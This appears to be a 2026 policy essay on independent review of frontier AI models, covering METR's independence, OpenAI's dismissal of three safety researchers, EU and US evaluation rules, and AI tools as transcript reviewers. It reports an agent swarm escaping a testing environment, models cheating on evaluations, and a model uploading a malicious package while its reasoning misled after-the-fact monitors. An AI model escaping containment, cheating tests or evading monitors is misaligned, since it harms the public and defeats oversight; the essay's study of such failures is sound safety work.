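METR is funded by donations. AI companies don't pay it for reviews, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models and credits for running them. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. In late 2025, it told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). A non-profit of that size couldn't easily replace the free access, so developers have some leverage over it.

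METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR staff would probably have to recuse themselves under the rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

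The complaint about social ties is fair, but those ties don't seem to have made METR lenient. It pointed out the miscounted survey answer and called the August report far from adequate. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in each of these reviews, and may have been right each time, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks the risk is high and Anthropic wants to carry on. If Anthropic then ended METR's access, METR could protest publicly but could not restore it.

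METR also works with many of the bodies that might otherwise check its judgment. It is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium run by NIST, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. A regulator that wants a second opinion on METR's work would therefore need to confirm that METR did not contribute to that opinion.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

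METR was also central to a dispute at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

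The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their account a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026) reports both sides in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

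The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send or how. But OpenAI hasn't said what information the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a real breach or used a minor one as an excuse.

The effect on future reviews may be much the same either way. Evaluators depend on insiders to tell them which records exist and which results surprised people. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If ten employees know of a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance drops to 40%. When only two people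 understand the problem, which is common where skills are scarce, the evaluator's chance drops from 36% to about 10%.

A developer has to be able to punish real leaks, and it can do so without frightening other staff if the rules are clear beforehand. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors' access should include staff interviews. The contract for a review could list the subjects staff may discuss, let the evaluator speak to any employee without a manager present, and protect anyone who answers in good faith within those limits. In light of Korbak's case, it could also require the company to explain its reasons to someone both sides trust, such as an independent director, before dismissing anyone over contact with an evaluator.

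### When a developer can't find an evaluator

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable models to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing the models themselves. Appendix 3.5 lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Small firms can ask the AI Office for help.

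Some exception of this kind is sensible. Without it, a shortage of evaluators could hold up every release, or developers would hire whoever was available and call them qualified. But because the developer runs the search for qualified evaluators, it can design the search to fail.

Suppose five firms could do a review and each independently has a 60% chance of being too busy. All five will be busy about 8% of the time. If the developer offers a low fee and only a few days' access, and half of the firms that would otherwise accept decline, the chance of finding nobody rises to about 33%. If no firm accepts, the developer can truthfully report that it looked for a reviewer and found none.

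Timing is another weakness. Twenty business days is only an example, and "early" is open to interpretation. A developer could open its call six weeks before a launch and close it after four weeks, leaving only two for the evaluation, and a good evaluator might decline to work on that schedule.

The duty to consider the extra uncertainty would constrain developers if they quantified that uncertainty. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and its own tests miss 20% of dangerous models but never reject a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.2%. If an outside evaluator who would catch half of the remaining dangerous models also clears it, the chance falls to about 1.1%. Going without the evaluator therefore doubles the risk, and a developer whose limit was 1.5% would have to add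 safeguards or delay the launch. A developer that invokes the exception and changes nothing else has evidently ignored the missing evaluation.

No developer seems to have said publicly that it used the exception. One may have done so without announcing it, since developers that sign the code report their safety measures to the AI Office, according to the text reproduced by Future of Life Institute. The Office could close most of the loophole by publishing, each time the exception is used, the fee, the length of access, when the call opened, how many evaluators applied and why the developer rejected them. People could then spot a fee far below the market rate and see which skills are really missing, so that governments could pay to train people in them.

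The AI Office is itself short of specialists, which limits how much of the offered help it can give small firms. Even with few people, it could do something useful, such as keeping a list of available evaluators and what each can test.

### American laws and voluntary standards

American states require less. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that train the largest models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. With each new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that they used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows the California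 model.

| Rule | Status | What it asks | Can a developer go without outside review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Disclosure of any outside assessment | Yes, if it discloses this |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same disclosure | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Independent evaluation of the most capable models | Yes, after a failed search |
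| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | Partnership with outside auditors or evaluators | Yes, at the cost of a broken promise |
| Great American AI Act | Draft bill | An auditor licensed by CAISSI, the government's testing centre | No, but it can ignore the auditor's advice |

SB 53 also protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about serious dangers. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would need some other protection. The events at OpenAI suggest that legislators should consider adding protection for such reports.

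Congress could still override the states. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. He doubts that the bill would clearly be better than no bill.

Voluntary standards fill in some of the detail that the laws omit. AEF-1 covers the evaluator's independence, and the government institutes' July 2026 guidance covers the quality of automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has written about third-party assessment from the perspective of the companies that commission it. Following all three would not give an evaluator a right of access, which only a contract or a law can provide.

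### Security, time and unsettled methods

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets that each would like to keep from the others and that foreign governments would like to steal. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

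Evaluators can reduce the danger by limiting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises and equipment, as the six METR staff do at Anthropic, so that confidential information stays on site. But a developer that owns the evaluators' computers may be able to see what they are looking for.

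Outside testing can also cause accidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models were supposed to be in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Before handing over a model without its usual safeguards, a developer could fairly ask the evaluator to prove that its test environment is isolated.

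The objection that embedded evaluators would delay releases is weaker. An evaluator who arrives two weeks before a launch has to learn the company's systems during the busiest weeks of the year, and will either delay the release or miss things. Embedded evaluators already know the systems, so they should cause less delay than repeated short visits, although they also have more time to befriend the staff, which could make them less independent.

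One objection from developers is that nobody yet knows how to do these reviews properly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, agrees that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and adds that a model which does well on alignment tests may just have learned to game them. But she concludes that companies should publish more of their evidence, because researchers can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on private judgment.

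Cotra's argument is stronger. When an accountant signs a company's accounts, readers can trust figures they never see because they know roughly how the accountant checked them. METR and Anthropic researchers read the same evidence about the speed of AI research, and both remained significantly uncertain about what it showed. Withholding evidence does more harm when the method for interpreting it is still in dispute, because other researchers might have interpreted it better.

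Some of the evidence will still have to stay secret. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second team can repeat a test without the public seeing the data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company's board, and in some cases a regulator, should receive the full report when the public gets a redacted one. Anthropic could also let a few qualified people with no ties to METR read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms, then publish whether they agree with METR. Their review would take a few weeks.

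## AI tools as a second reviewer

A second team of human reviewers may need weeks that a small institute can't spare, and AI tools can read much faster. A reviewer might give a tool routine work, such as running tests, reading logs and summarising documents, or use it for a second opinion on evidence she also judges herself. She might also let it replace her, so that nobody reads what the tool has approved.

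AI tools that help with routine review work can ease the shortage of qualified reviewers if someone can check their output with little effort. A tool that gives second opinions or replaces the reviewer also has to make different mistakes from the model under review.

### What the tools do now

Most of these tools read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Britain's AI Security Institute produces thousands of them, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

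The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wanted to know whether models had cheated in its tests, but it had too many transcripts to read by hand. It gave each transcript to three AI models, with a list of known tricks, and averaged their confidence that the tested model had cheated (CAISI, 2025). People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

The British institute uses a similar monitor. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Staff estimated how much cheating the monitor misses by running it on cases they had already found by hand, and they treat its counts as minimums. They still review transcripts themselves before publishing results about what a model can do, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

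A newer tool from the institute turns a long test into a timeline. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) applied it to an AI agent tasked with doing research and writing a paper. The agent and the helpers it delegated work to produced almost 13 million tokens, or fragments of text. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing, but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. A reviewer can trace each label on the timeline to the passage behind it and check it herself. But Pilditch and colleagues warn that AI analysis can also make a test harder to understand, because the tool produces still more text to interpret and its output can sound overconfident.

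AI tools are erratic as a source of second opinions. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for four kinds of flaw in AI tests and compared their verdicts with people's. Depending on the flaw and the AI model behind the scanner, a single scanner caught between 17% and 93% of the flawed transcripts and wrongly flagged between 3% and 16% of the sound ones. The scanners did worst at spotting broken software, probably because they lacked information about what the test's designers had intended. But they also found flaws that people would have struggled to find unaided. In one widely used test, for example, a model was supposed to run code and read the labels off the resulting graph, but the labels were already written in the code.

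AI has already replaced human readers where there is too much for people to read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, using its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again, which is good evidence that the search could find similar incidents, but weaker evidence that it could find ones that look different.

### How often models make the same mistakes

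Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so researchers first subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure of similarity is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

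If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The similarity is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer. It compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

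*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies.

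Both papers tested models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from safety reviews. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used newer models as judges to pick the better of two answers. The table gives the results on 400 pairs of answers. Its fourth column applies the formula for the effective number of independent reviewers.

| Panel of judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Worth how many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
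|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. A regulator that consulted all three would get the equivalent of less than one and a half independent opinions.

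Adding the small open models doubled the number of independent opinions, but the three best models still did slightly better without them. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time on average, and the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate, at 71% against 68% for the leading models' vote. Adding weaker judges may therefore help most on questions that the best models often get wrong, which is also where a reviewer most needs help.

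People's errors overlap too, but perhaps less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, two models whose errors correlate at 0.77 are worth about 1.1 independent forecasters, while two people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about 1.7.

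The overlap in errors varies between pairs of AI tools, so an evaluator should measure it before counting two tools as two opinions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12, though on only 62 questions. But tools that look quite different can share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident mistakes made by another kind of AI judge.

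A reviewer can find some of the errors two AI tools share without knowing the right answers, by looking for contradictions that both make, such as answering yes to a question and also to its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such contradictions to estimate the minimum overlap between two models' errors. The method finds nothing if both tools are wrong without contradicting themselves.

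### Judges that favour their own kind

Shared errors also affect the marks one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

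Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking, it marks that answer as right. The judges in their study overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Researchers disagree about whether models also prefer their own work because it is their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own family of models by about as much. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would be a poor safeguard. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which writing style couldn't reveal the author. Judges there showed no preference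 for their own work when they didn't know whose work they were marking, but they preferred work labelled as their own, even when the label was false.

Some of a judge's apparent bias toward its own answers may just be poor judgment on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes separating the two by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model. A reviewer can choose a tool before this dispute is settled, because a judge that approves the mistakes of related models is a poor check on them whatever the cause.

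### A tool from the developer under review

A developer might offer an outside evaluator one of the developer's own models to read the transcripts. This tool would be fast, familiar with the developer's systems and probably free, but it would not be an independent check, even if the developer were completely honest. The tool and the model under review probably learned from much of the same data, so the tool may miss a danger that the developer trained neither of them to avoid. It may also be lenient, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models acting as monitors went easier on their own actions. The developer would also choose the tool's version, and could choose its instructions and its threshold for flagging something as suspicious.

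In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the transcripts of its incidents. They would have missed this one because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

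One way to reduce shared errors is to use a rival's model or an open one as the reviewer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a frontier model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. An evaluator can also run an open model on her own computers, which matters because few developers would let her send their transcripts to a competitor. But the small open models in the experiment were right only about two-thirds of the time. A better open model would miss less, but its errors would probably overlap more with those of the developer's model.

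Evaluators can also test the tool with planted faults, much as a lab can test a human reviewer. Mohl and colleagues planted faults while building their scanners because real ones were too rare to learn from. Such a test would expose a tool that is lenient or badly set up, as long as the developer doesn't know which faults to expect. It can't show how the tool would handle a fault that nobody thought to plant.

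Another safeguard is for people to read some of what the tool passed, ideally without knowing the tool's verdict. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of both government institutes, METR and others, recommends this, as well as retesting the tool whenever the model behind it changes. Human review of a sample is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on another AI model or on someone guessing the fault in advance, though CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

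With all these safeguards, an evaluator could reasonably use a developer's tool to decide what to read first. If the tool flags nothing, she still shouldn't treat that as evidence that a model is safe.

### Forty hours and 2,000 transcripts

A reviewer has 40 hours to look for serious faults in 2,000 transcripts. Assume that 40 of the transcripts (2%) contain a serious fault, that reading a transcript from scratch takes her 15 minutes, and that she never misses a fault in what she reads. Without an AI tool, she could read 160 transcripts and would find about three faults.

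Suppose the reviewer now has a tool that cites the suspicious passage, so that checking a flagged transcript takes her only six minutes. The table compares two such tools, using assumed miss and false-alarm rates close to those Mohl and colleagues measured for two AI models that looked for leaked answers.

| | Eager tool | Strict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed miss rate | 30% | 60% |
| Assumed false-alarm rate | 16% | 5% |
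| Transcripts flagged | 342, of which 28 are faulty | 114, of which 16 are faulty |
| Hours to check every flag | 34 | 11 |
| Hours left for transcripts the tool passed | 6 | 29 |
| Passed transcripts she can read | 23 of 1,658 | 114 of 1,886 |
| Faulty transcripts among those passed | 12 | 24 |
| Chance that she finds at least one of them | 15% | 78% |

The eager tool is the better choice, even though it wastes much more of her time on false alarms. She finds about 28 faults with it, whereas with the strict tool she finds 17 or 18, including the one or two she can expect from 29 hours of re-checking.

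She finds about 0.8 faults per hour checking the eager tool's flags, compared with about 0.03 per hour checking the transcripts it passed. If she only wanted to find as many faults as possible, she should keep checking flags until fewer than about one in 350 of those remaining marked a real fault.

But she doesn't know the tool's miss rate, and the transcripts it passed may contain a kind of fault that nobody told it to look for. She should spend the remaining six hours, about 15% of her time, on 23 of them picked at random. She should read these before the flagged transcripts, because otherwise she will drop them first when the flags take longer than planned.

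Six hours of reading isn't enough to show that the passed transcripts are clean. Mohl and colleagues calculate that people who notice 80% of faults need to read about 75 transcripts without finding one to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. That would take her 19 hours and leave 21 for the flags, enough to check 210 of the 342. If she chose those 210 at random, she would miss about 11 faults that the tool had found. If she found no faults in the 75 transcripts, she could conclude only that fewer than about 83 of the passed transcripts were faulty, when the true number is 12.

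Planting faults is an easier way to estimate the miss rate. A colleague could add 20 faults to the batch before the tool checks it. If the tool caught 14 of them, the reviewer could conclude that it probably misses between about 12% and 54% of faults of that kind. That range is wide, but the test would still expose a tool that misses nearly everything.

With an extra day, she could have a second AI model read the transcripts too. Mohl and colleagues found that counting a flag from either model raised the share of leaked answers caught from 70% to 75%. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the share would have risen to about 83%, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. At the observed rate, the second model would find two of the 12 missed faults and add about 80 flags, which would take her eight hours to check. That is far more productive than reading passed transcripts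 at random, but both tools would still miss the other ten faults. Her report should state how many transcripts a person read and how many only the tools read.
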